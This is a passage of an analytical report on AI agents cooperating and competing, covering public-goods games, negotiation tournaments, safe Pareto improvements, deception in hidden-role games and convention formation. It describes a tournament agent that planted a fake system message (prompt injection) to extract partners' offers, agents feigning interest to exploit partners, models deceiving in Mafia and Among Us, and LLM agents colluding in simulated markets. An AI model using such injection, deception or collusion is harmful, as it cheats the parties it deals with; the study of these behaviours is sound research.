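| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
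| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Like people, the most cooperative models contributed a lot and chose the group with sanctions. But every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the reverse. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than the others. For example, o1-mini's agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of cases, and some explained that giving nothing would maximize their own payoff.

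Here too, contributions did not reliably predict welfare. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini's agents contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini's but earned less, probably because they punished each other so much. They would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. This result comes from a single run. GPT-4o's agents earned the most and hardly punished, although their lead over Llama's was small compared with the variation between runs.

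A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so rewards waste less than punishments. But rewards have to continue for as long as the group wants people to contribute, while a credible threat of punishment uses no tokens once everyone complies. Rewards also allow a milder kind of exploiter, one that contributes enough to earn rewards but never gives any.

The experiment doesn't show whether sanctions favor cooperators among AI agents. Every group contained copies of one model, and none had instructions to exploit the others. There was also no control condition without the option to sanction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found the same contrast between Llama and o1-mini when they changed the game's settings and the wording of the prompt. But they ran all the models in early 2025, and by late 2026 developers had released several newer generations.

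When AI agents play the same game as the people in these experiments, punishment should still destroy value if it doesn't change anyone's behavior, and punishing contributors should still weaken the incentive to contribute. The human motives for punishing are less likely to carry over. People punish free riders partly because they are angry, while an AI agent may do it only if its training or instructions lead it to. A bakery could instruct its agent to fine any partner that stops paying for the flour laboratory, whatever the fine costs to impose. That would make the threat credible without anger, but a free-riding bakery could just as easily instruct its own agent to retaliate every time.

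## Bargaining experiments with AI agents

Punishment helps to enforce a deal, but the parties have to reach one first. Two kinds of skill help them bargain. Integrative skill increases the total that the two sides share, while distributive skill gets one side a larger part of it. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie drew this distinction in their 1965 work on labor negotiations. If cooperators mainly needed integrative skill and exploiters mainly needed distributive skill, developers could try to improve integrative skill alone.

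### The two-issue example

Suppose the bakery and the mill have to agree on when the mill delivers and when the bakery pays. Getting its way on delivery is worth 8 points to the bakery and 2 to the mill, and the values are reversed for payment. If they split each issue in half, each gets 4 + 1 = 5 points. If the bakery chooses the delivery time and the mill chooses the payment time, each gets 8. Negotiation researchers call this kind of exchange logrolling.

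A bakery that won both issues would get 10 points, only 2 more than it gets from the trade, but the mill would lose all 8 of its points.

To find the trade, at least one side has to learn what the other cares about. Revealing your priorities helps to create value, but it also lets the other side exploit you. David Lax and James Sebenius called this the negotiator's dilemma. Suppose the bakery admits that it mostly cares about delivery. The mill could pretend that delivery matters a lot to it too, concede half of it as if that were a sacrifice, and demand full control over payment in return. The mill would then get 9 points and the bakery 4.

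| | Mill is open | Mill pretends |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery is open** | 8, 8 | 4, 9 |
| **Bakery pretends** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues reported in *Deal or No Deal?* that agents they had trained to bargain learned a similar trick, feigning interest in things they didn't value so that they could concede them later.

We can use the table to ask whom integrative skill helps. Suppose that without it everybody splits the issues and gets 5. Once agents can find trades, cooperators are open and exploiters pretend. If a share *p* of agents are cooperators, the averages are

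cooperators: 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p

exploiters: 9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 4p

The skill raises average welfare from 5 to 5 + 3*p*, so it passes on the welfare reading whatever the mix of agents. It fails on the gap reading because exploiters always gain 1 point more than cooperators. If fewer than a quarter of agents are cooperators, the cooperators would do better never to discuss their priorities.

Cooperators do better if they can detect the pretense. Suppose they detect it with probability *q* and then insist on splitting both issues. When half the agents are cooperators, cooperators average 6 + 0.5*q* and exploiters average 7 − 2*q*, so cooperators do better than exploiters if *q* is above 0.4.

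Repeated dealing also helps, but only if the victim finds out about the lie. Suppose the bakery is open with the mill until it discovers a lie, then pretends in every later deal. If it discovers every lie after the deal, the mill does better by being honest when the chance of another deal is at least 25 percent. If it discovers only one lie in five, that chance must be at least 62.5 percent.

### A tournament of negotiating agents

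The largest experiment so far took its design from Axelrod's tournaments. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators. The 278 entrants, from over 40 countries, produced 451 agents, which held 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment compared only their instructions.

In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: a distributive negotiation over the price of a chair, a rental contract, and an employment contract. Each contract covered several issues on which the two sides had different priorities. In the contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and received 500 if it reached no deal.

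The researchers used another model, GPT-4.5, to score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing that one understood the other side's needs, while dominance meant being forceful and pressing one's own needs. An agent could be high on both or low on both.

Warmer agents earned more points in the contract negotiations, created more joint value with their partners and got better prices for the chair. Their partners also rated them more highly. More dominant agents got better prices but had no significant advantage on the other measures.

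The picture changes if we look only at completed deals:

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate of agreement** | Higher | Lower |
| **Own points, contract deals only** | Lower | Higher |
| **Joint value, contract deals only** | No significant difference | No significant advantage |

So warm agents did well mostly because they reached agreements, and less because their agreements were good for them. For example, suppose a warm agent closes 90 percent of its negotiations and earns 1,800 points per deal, while a dominant one closes 75 percent and earns 2,000. If each failure earns 500 points, the warm agent averages 1,670 points per negotiation and the dominant one 1,625.

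Completed deals are a biased sample, so they don't rule out a link between warmth and integrative skill. A warm agent may reach agreement in difficult negotiations that a dominant one would have abandoned, and these deals would lower its average. Warm agents also asked more questions, which is an obvious way to find out what a partner wants.

The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. The partners' ratings also came from AI agents, although they correlated fairly well with human ratings (r = 0.58).

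### Warm exploiters

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result on warmth with Axelrod's finding that "nice" strategies did well. Axelrod called a strategy nice if it never defects first, which is a propensity, whereas warmth is a manner of negotiating that exploiters can also adopt.

According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), an entrant called "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to put building rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It was good at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it, and its partners liked it. An openly ruthless agent called "The Art of the Deal" did much worse because other agents kept walking away.

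Exploiters that were easy to recognize therefore did poorly in the tournament. This gives cooperators some protection, but it also gives exploiters a reason to become more pleasant.

Another agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. It sent its partners a fake system message that asked them to list their offers from opening to final and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. It then used the answers against them. It was one of the best agents at claiming value, but its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 12 percent. Those ratings counted toward the competition's ranking, but each negotiation was a single encounter, so dissatisfied partners couldn't refuse to deal with it again.

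The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations was instructed to prepare at length before each one, working out how much each issue mattered, what the other side might want and when to walk away. It hid this analysis from its partners. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, and its partners rated it second-highest of all the agents. MIT Sloan reports that the overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared similarly.

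These two agents suggest that, in the negotiator's dilemma, an agent has to share something about its priorities to make a trade possible but doesn't have to share its limit, the worst deal it would accept. In the two-issue example, the bakery can tell the mill that delivery matters more than payment without mentioning that it would settle for 4 points. Skill at discovering priorities has an integrative use, though exploiters can abuse it. Skill at extracting a partner's limit is mostly distributive, except where knowing the limit saves a deal that would otherwise fail.

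### Stronger models against weaker ones

If businesses choose their own AI agents, some will have better ones than others. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this difference in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They had nine models bargain over the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer had one of five budgets, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

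To measure the effect of pairing models of unequal strength, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that all the pairings below completed.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from retail price | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| **GPT-3.5** | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
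| **Qwen2.5-14B** | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers. The last column probably understates the sellers' losses, because it shows revenue, not profit. If a product costs the seller 70 percent of the usual price, a 14 percent drop in price wipes out almost half the profit. But the average price was over $1.4 million, so the changes mostly reflect sales of the most expensive houses.

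Model size had a similar effect. In a separate test with six versions of Qwen2.5, larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

A seller's total profit depends on both its profit per sale and how many sales it makes. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but made few sales, while GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen models sold often at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and number of sales best, and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

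Some of the weaker agents' losses did not require a skilled opponent. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of cases when buying and sold below cost in 7.9 percent when selling, compared with 1.7 and 0.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Several models told the seller their budget when asked, even though their instructions discouraged it. When the budget was above the retail price, the seller sometimes raised its price to match the budget, and the buyer accepted.

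Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with larger budgets bargained less. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest, although buyers were always told to get the lowest price they could. Keeping to a limit without revealing it therefore looks like a mostly protective skill. It would save a cooperator from giving money away and help an exploiter only by preventing the same mistakes.

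Most of these models are old, and GPT-3.5 was already outdated in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* used newer ones and real goods. Each participant told Claude what they wanted to sell, their asking prices and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded in four parallel Slack channels. In two channels every agent ran on Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, and in the other two some ran on the smaller Haiku. Afterward, participants met to exchange the items.

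The experiment ran for a week in December 2025 at Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. People represented by Opus 4.5 did better financially than those represented by Haiku 4.5, but many participants didn't notice the difference. Enterprise DNA puts an Opus seller's advantage at $2.68, based on 161 items that sold in at least two of the four channels.

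The sums are small, but the failure to notice may matter more. A bakery that doesn't know its agent is getting worse deals has no reason to replace the agent, demand better terms or look for another mill.

### New value or the partner's loss

A stronger agent's gain can come from new value, from its partner's share, or from both. To tell which, we need to know how both sides' payoffs changed. The table shows what the bakery could gain in the two-issue example, starting from the deal that splits both issues.

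| New deal | Bakery's gain | Mill's gain | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade issues openly (8, 8)** | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| **Trade after pretending (9, 4)** | +4 | −1 | 3 |
| **Bakery wins both issues (10, 0)** | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The bakery's own score rises down the table, while the new value falls. A benchmark that ranked agents by their own scores would put the most exploitative agent first.

In the comparison of strong and weak models, the stronger agent's whole gain came from its partner because of how the experiment was designed. The agents bargained only over price, so every dollar the buyer saved came from the seller, and the researchers compared only negotiations that ended in a deal. Stronger models might also be better at finding trades between issues, but a negotiation over price alone can't test that. A stronger agent can still create value in a price negotiation by closing a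 good deal that a weaker one would have missed, so the rate of agreement needs to be measured separately.

Project Deal is harder to interpret. Suppose a Haiku agent sells a bicycle for $60 and an Opus agent sells the same bicycle in another channel for $65. The Opus agent may have pushed the same buyer harder, costing the buyer $5, or it may have found somebody who wanted the bicycle more, in which case nobody had to lose. Researchers can't tell which happened from the price alone. They would also need to know what the bicycle was worth to each buyer.

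The tournament measured all three things, so it comes closest to separating the skills. Agents with more dominant instructions got a larger share but reached fewer agreements, while those with warmer instructions reached more agreements. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so it seems possible to change one without changing the effect of the other. But the tournament varied only the instructions given to a single model, so it can't show whether training a model to find trades would also make it better at claiming value.

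To learn how training changes an agent's bargaining, a developer could test it in different pairings before and after. *PieArena*, a 2026 benchmark based on negotiation exercises from business school courses, has a suitable design because it pairs each model with copies of itself, with other models and with people. When two copies bargain, neither has an advantage in skill, so a higher combined total suggests integrative skill. When different models bargain, the split shows which is better at claiming value.

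Choosing what to reward during training is harder. If developers reward an agent for its own points, it learns both skills, since both raise its score. If they reward it for the joint total, it learns to find trades but has no reason to resist a bad price, because the price doesn't change the total, so it would cooperate but be easy to exploit. Developers could reward the joint total and penalize deals that leave the agent with much less than its partner. But an exploiter who got hold of this agent could still use its skill at reading priorities, perhaps just by giving it new instructions.

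### Making failed bargaining cheaper

Even skilled negotiators sometimes fail to agree, for instance because each has already committed to demanding 60 percent. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage in such cases. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between AI systems, has a research agenda on it.

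A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. Roughly, they bargain as if failing to reach a deal would be as harmful as ever, but arrange for it to do less harm.

Suppose the bakery and the mill each demand 60 of 100 points. If neither backs down, they go to court, where each has an even chance of winning everything and pays 20 points in legal fees, so each can expect 30 points. They could instead keep the same demands but agree in advance that, if talks fail, they will simulate the trial with a coin toss and honor the result. Each can then expect 50 points.

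A different version, which researchers call a surrogate goal, applies to threats. Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn down the bakery's warehouse. The bakery could build an agent that gives in to threats to delete a certain worthless file exactly as often as to threats against the warehouse. Deleting a file is easier and less risky than arson, so the extortionist should threaten the file instead. If the agent refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, the bakery loses nothing of value.

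In both versions, the sides make the same demands as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this a major advantage, because an agent that lowered its demands would be easier to exploit and one that raised them would cause more conflict. But it also means that safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage exploitation can do without reducing the amount an extortionist can take. They pass under the welfare reading, but under the gap reading the result depends on which side had more to lose from a fight. If the mill's legal fees were 30 points and the bakery's were 10, the mill would gain three times as much from the coin toss.

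Agents may also change their demands once they know that failing to agree does less harm. Suppose the mill can demand 50 points, which the bakery always accepts, or 60, which it accepts half the time. If failure means going to court, demanding 60 earns the mill 45 points on average, so it demands 50. If failure means a coin toss, demanding 60 earns it 55 on average, so it demands 60. The bakery's average then falls from 50 points to 45, even though the coin toss was supposed to help both sides.

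For this reason, a bakery should join only if the mill's demands don't depend on whether it joins. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence. A stricter condition is that the mill demands no more than it would have if it had known from the start that the bakery wouldn't join. A mill could meet the first condition and fail the second by demanding 60 from every bakery because it expects most of them to join. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

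Another obstacle is that the sides may prefer different safe Pareto improvements and end up bargaining over those. A 2024 paper by Anthony DiGiovanni and others gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, but it assumes that agents commit at the same time, can verify how the other would have acted in other circumstances, and don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. Bakeries and mills would struggle today to verify how each other's AI agents would have acted.

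A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other commitments. Otherwise, the agent could set its demands knowing that it no longer has anything real to lose. A developer might also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a strict rule that an AI system must never change its goals without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human could be reached at the time.

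The case for safe Pareto improvements is still almost entirely theoretical. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether giving the models reading material about them helps. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the idea, even with a lot of background material.

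## Producing and detecting deception in experiments with AI agents

The mill in the opening example lost money because it believed in a rival offer that the bakery's agent had made up. Skill at detecting lies would have protected the mill from an exploiter who gained by telling them. If developers could improve detection without also improving deception, this would seem to be an unusually clear case of asymmetric benefit.

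Detection can also help exploiters. If the bakery claims it can't pay more, a mill that detects lies perfectly learns whether to keep pushing for a higher price.

The abilities to produce and detect deception may also be hard to develop separately, because work on each yields training examples for the other. Developers can use the same labeled lies to train an agent to detect lies or to tell them.

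### Games with hidden roles

Researchers mostly study these skills using party games in which a few players secretly work against the rest. In Mafia, also called Werewolf, the hidden minority kills a player each night. By day, the survivors discuss who did it and vote to remove a suspect. The same games give each model a score for deceiving, based on its results in the minority, and a score for detecting deception, based on its results in the majority.

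O'Gara (2023) built an early version for language models, *Hoodwinked*. Players look for the key to a locked house while one of them tries to kill the others. After each murder, every survivor makes a statement and votes on whom to banish. O'Gara paired four OpenAI models in every combination and ran 50 or 100 games per pairing. The table gives every pairing equal weight.

| Model | How often others banished it as the killer | How often it banished the killer |
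|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3 Ada** | 53% | 30% |
| **GPT-3 Curie** | 61% | 34% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 29% | 57% |
| **GPT-4** | 31% | 53% |

The two newer models did much better in both roles. Upgrading both sides from GPT-3 Curie to GPT-4 cut the banishment rate from 56 to 26 percent, so deception apparently improved more than detection. But upgrading both from Ada, the weakest model, to GPT-4 cut the rate only from 32 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance.

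O'Gara found that more advanced killers were about as likely as weaker ones to kill in front of a witness. Their advantage showed up mainly in the votes of players who hadn't seen the murder, so it probably came from what the killers said.

Even so, discussion helped the innocent players overall. With GPT-3 Curie, they banished the killer in 55 percent of games with discussion and 33 percent without. But discussion made eyewitnesses less likely to vote for the killer, lowering their rate from 82 percent to 70 percent. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted for the killer.

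### The Among Us study

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compares the two skills most directly. It uses a text version of the video game of that name, in which five crewmates repair a spaceship while two impostors pretend to help and try to kill them. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates win by finishing the repairs or ejecting both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting 50 time steps.

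The researchers gave the models the rules but no examples of how to deceive. They ran 2,054 games with 18 popular models, assigned to the seven seats at random, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. Every model starts at 1500. If an impostor's rating is *I* and the crewmates' average rating is *C*, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

A win raises the impostor's rating by 32(1 − E) points and a loss lowers it by 32E, where E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. For example, an impostor rated 1600 has a 64 percent chance of winning against crewmates who average 1500, so a win adds 11.5 points and a loss subtracts 20.5. A similar calculation for crewmates gives each model a detection rating.

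Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason through tasks, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others. Smaller models without this training detected deception about as well as the most advanced ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted both ratings against release dates and found that newer models were better at deceiving, but they found no such trend for detection.

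This is worrying for cooperators, because it suggests that ordinary progress in AI helps liars more than it helps their partners. But the design may exaggerate the difference, because impostors play in teams of two and crewmates in teams of five. If a team is as strong as its average member, replacing one player with a better one improves an impostor team by half the difference in skill between the two players, but a crew by only a fifth. Detection ratings would then spread out only 40 percent as far as deception ratings, even if models differed equally in both skills.

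The detection rating also measures more than detection, since a crewmate can win by finishing repairs without identifying an impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that the deception rating measures how well a model can deceive, not how likely it is to do so.

### A simpler game and a third skill

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a single confrontation. A detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies it, and a villager who knows nothing has to decide whom to believe. With 10 models and 14,000 games, they estimated three skills: the mafioso's deception (*m*), the detective's disclosure (*d*) and the villager's detection (*v*). In their model, the log-odds that the mafioso wins are

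v × (m − d)

If the two speakers are equally convincing, the villager guesses. Otherwise, a higher *v* makes the villager more likely to side with the more convincing one, who isn't always the detective.

| Villager's detection (*v*) | Mafioso wins if *m* − *d* is −1 | Mafioso wins if *m* − *d* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 27% | 73% |
| **2** | 12% | 88% |

Detection, as defined in the model, can therefore help a liar who is more persuasive than the honest witness. Better disclosure always helps the honest side, as long as *v* is positive. The formula predicted the results of pairings that weren't used to fit it fairly well, but it was least accurate when it gave the mafioso a high chance of winning, so the 88 percent estimate is less reliable than the 12 percent estimate.

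The models differed widely. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. In one game, Claude called the detective's certainty "compelling", said it was inclined to believe her, and then voted against her. Larger models had no consistent advantage in any of the three roles. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini was the best at disclosure and almost always identified the mafioso in the first round, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 70 percent of its games. A cooperator like Llama might gain more from learning to speak up than from its partners learning to detect lies.

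This result only partly agrees with the Among Us study. Both studies found that more advanced models weren't reliably better at detecting deception, but Costa and Vicente didn't find that they were reliably better at deceiving either.

*WOLF*, a 2025 benchmark by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues that uses the game Werewolf, also describes language models as convincing deceivers but weak detectors. It scores individual statements, so a model gets no credit for its teammates' work. Listeners must identify the type of deception, if any, in each statement. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) extends this approach by measuring how an accusation changes a listener's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. This measurement matters because mafiosi in the simpler game nearly always responded to the detective with an accusation of their own, so a listener who believed accusations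 too readily could punish the honest player.

Many deceptive statements contain no outright lie. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger that language models in Among Us mostly equivocate. If a bakery tells a mill that it is "talking to other suppliers", it may leave the same impression as if it had invented an offer, but the mill has much less to check.

High scores may not show that a model understands its opponents. Mittal (2026) notes in *Triadic Werewolf* that every clue in a two-sided game points to one hidden side, so a model can do well by recognizing suspicious language without thinking about anyone's incentives. Mittal adds a third role, the Jester, to make this approach harder.

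Newer models have also played Werewolf, but with less informative scoring. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Google DeepMind and Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard in January 2026. Every model plays both sides, but the leaderboard combines the results into one rating, so we can't use it to tell whether detection has begun to catch up with deception.

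### How well people detect lies

People are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a review by Bond and DePaulo, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54 percent of the time on average. They recognized 47 percent of lies and mistook 39 percent of truths for lies.

Grok 3 Mini's result of 85.7 percent is far better, but its task was easier because it had the information that one of the two other players was lying, as well as the detective's correct accusation. Direct comparisons between models and people are also difficult within the same game. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that language models usually take turns in these games, whereas people can speak whenever they like.

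*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. It also raised more than three times as much additional money for charity as professional canvassers did.

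Persuasion doesn't require deception, but listeners in this study could barely tell when a persuader had strayed from the truth. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. Scott Alexander hoped that debate would favor whoever is right, but this sort of persuasion looks more like what he calls a symmetric weapon, one that works equally well for either side.

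Some of the inaccurate claims may have been honest mistakes, and the listeners had little time to check anything. The AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. An AI agent could check claims much faster than a human listener, so these results may not apply to negotiations between agents.

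### The cost of false alarms

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the agents it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mills are deceivers, and the bakery's agent flags 80 percent of the deceivers but also 10 percent of the honest mills. It flags 80 deceivers and 90 honest mills, so only 80 of the 170 flagged mills, or about 47 percent, are deceivers. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of deceivers, and includes the average person from the 2006 review for comparison.

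| Deceivers among all mills | Deceivers among those the AI agent flags | Deceivers among those a person flags |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 7% | 1% |
| **5%** | 30% | 6% |
| **10%** | 47% | 12% |
| **50%** | 89% | 55% |

Detectors look better in hidden-role games than they would in most markets because so many of the players are deceivers. In Among Us, two players in seven are impostors, so 76 percent of the players this detector flagged would be impostors.

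Who benefits depends on what the bakery does with a warning. As in the warranty example, the bakery gains 3 points from trusting an honest mill and loses 5 from trusting a dishonest one, and any mill gains 4 points from being trusted. If the bakery trusts all 1,000 mills, it earns 2,200 points. The next table shows what changes if it refuses every flagged mill, or if it investigates each one, losing half a point per investigation but always learning the truth.

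| Response to a flag | Bakery | Honest mills | Dishonest mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuse to trade** | +130 | −360 | −320 |
| **Investigate first** | +315 | 0 | −320 |

Refusing flagged mills hurts the exploiters, but the bakery and the honest mills together lose 230 points, assuming that the rejected mills find no other buyer. Investigating the flagged mills first leaves the cooperators ahead. This result depends on the detector, because investigating all 1,000 mills would use up 500 points, exactly as many as it would save.

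If fewer than about 7 percent of mills are dishonest and the bakery can't investigate, it does better to ignore the warnings and trade with every mill. Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the remaining deceivers. If the detector's false alarms were halved, 64 percent of the mills it flagged would be dishonest, compared with 53 percent if it caught all 100 deceivers.

### Whether detection can advance alone

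Work on detection often produces examples of deception. Costa and Vicente suggest using their game logs to train detectors, and *AVCORP* (2026) labels the deceptive tactic in each statement for the same purpose. Crewmates rarely lie, so *Telling FIBS* (2026) had to instruct models to lie in that role to get labeled examples. Someone developing an exploiter could study the same material.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that someone could use their game to train better deceivers. They consider the risk fairly low, partly because such a model wouldn't be better than others at economically valuable work. This seems too optimistic when agents are used to negotiate deals, since a convincing lie about a rival offer can be worth a lot of money.

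In the Among Us ratings, however, deception improved but detection did not. If sharing examples tied the two skills tightly together, we would expect both to improve, so they may be separable. This result doesn't show that detection can improve alone, though. None of these game studies ran the more direct test of training a model to detect lies and then measuring whether it had become a better liar.

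If detection doesn't improve as a by-product of general progress, deliberate work on it is easier to justify. A developer who can inspect the model can look for deception in its internal activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that simple classifiers reading this activity could identify deception very accurately. The mill sees only what the bakery's agent says and does, so it can look for signs of lying in the agent's language or ask for evidence. The safest kind of detection may be the one that relies least on studying lies. Asking the supposed rival to confirm its offer needs no examples of past lies, and practice at it teaches an agent little about how to deceive. It also produces fewer false alarms, because an honest bakery with a real offer can usually prove it.

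## Coordination and convention-finding in experiments with AI agents

Sometimes agents want the same thing, so they have no reason to lie. Suppose one AI agent drives a bakery's van and another drives a mill's truck, and they meet every morning on a narrow lane. Each can keep to its own left or its own right. They can pass if they choose the same side, but otherwise both have to stop and reverse.

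| | Truck keeps left | Truck keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Van keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Van keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game of pure coordination, both players get the same payoff in every cell, so an exploiter can't gain at the other player's expense. A driver that lies about which side it will use loses its own point too. "I'll keep left" therefore passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests for a believable promise.

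This makes coordination the least disputed of the cooperative capabilities, but in this game it helps cooperators and exploiters equally. Drivers that choose at random match half the time and average 0.5 points, while drivers that always match get 1. Both types therefore gain half a point, so the skill passes on the welfare reading but ties on the gap reading.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random guesses match 1 percent of the time, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100. If both players chose evenly among those three, they would match a third of the time. Schelling called options that stand out like this focal points.

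Focal points help agents coordinate the first time they meet, and conventions help them after that. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, even though a different one would have worked just as well. Driving on the left is an example.

An agent can use its knowledge of what others find obvious against them. For example, an agent that can predict which number a baker would pick can also make a good guess at the combination of the bakery's safe.

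### When interests start to differ

The stag hunt adds risk. In Farrell and Rabin's version, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is at least 87.5 percent likely to do the same. If a hunter promises to hunt stag and its partner believes the promise, the hunter still does best by keeping it, so the main danger is mistrust.

In the "battle of the sexes", both players want to match but disagree about how. Suppose the bakery and the mill need to use the same booking system, and each prefers its own. A side gets 3 points if both use its system, 2 if both use the other's, and nothing if they differ. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each averages 1.2. If the mill refuses to use any system but its own and the bakery gives in, the mill gains 1.8 points and the bakery 0.8. Both are better off, but the side that refuses to budge gains more than the side that gives in,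 so the choice of system becomes a matter for bargaining.

Groups that coordinate well can also harm outsiders. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), LLM agents tended to cooperate in a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce. In a real market, such cooperation would cost the firms' customers money. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents whose joint projects led to an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

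### How conventions arise among LLM agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether LLM agents can develop a convention that nobody planned. In each trial, 24 agents running on the same model met in random pairs. Each agent in a pair named a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their last five interactions but weren't told that they belonged to a larger group. The researchers shuffled the list every time so that agents couldn't coordinate by choosing the first letter.

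With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

All ten letters were equally good, but some won much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no preference at the start. A simpler test with two letters, Q and M, helps explain why. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 51 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance. But agents that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had failed in the opposite order went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this gradually pushed populations toward M. A developer who tested only new agents, one at a time, would have missed the bias. Such a bias could matter a lot in a game like the battle of the sexes, where the choice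 of convention affects who gets more.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned this behavior from their training data. The objection weakens the claim that conventions arise spontaneously. It matters less to a bakery that only wants its agent to coordinate, unless the agent faces a problem unlike anything in its training data.

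### How a minority can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter. With Llama 3, as few as 2 percent of agents, or one in a population of 48, could overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, it could take 67 percent. In experiments with people, the threshold has been about 25 percent.

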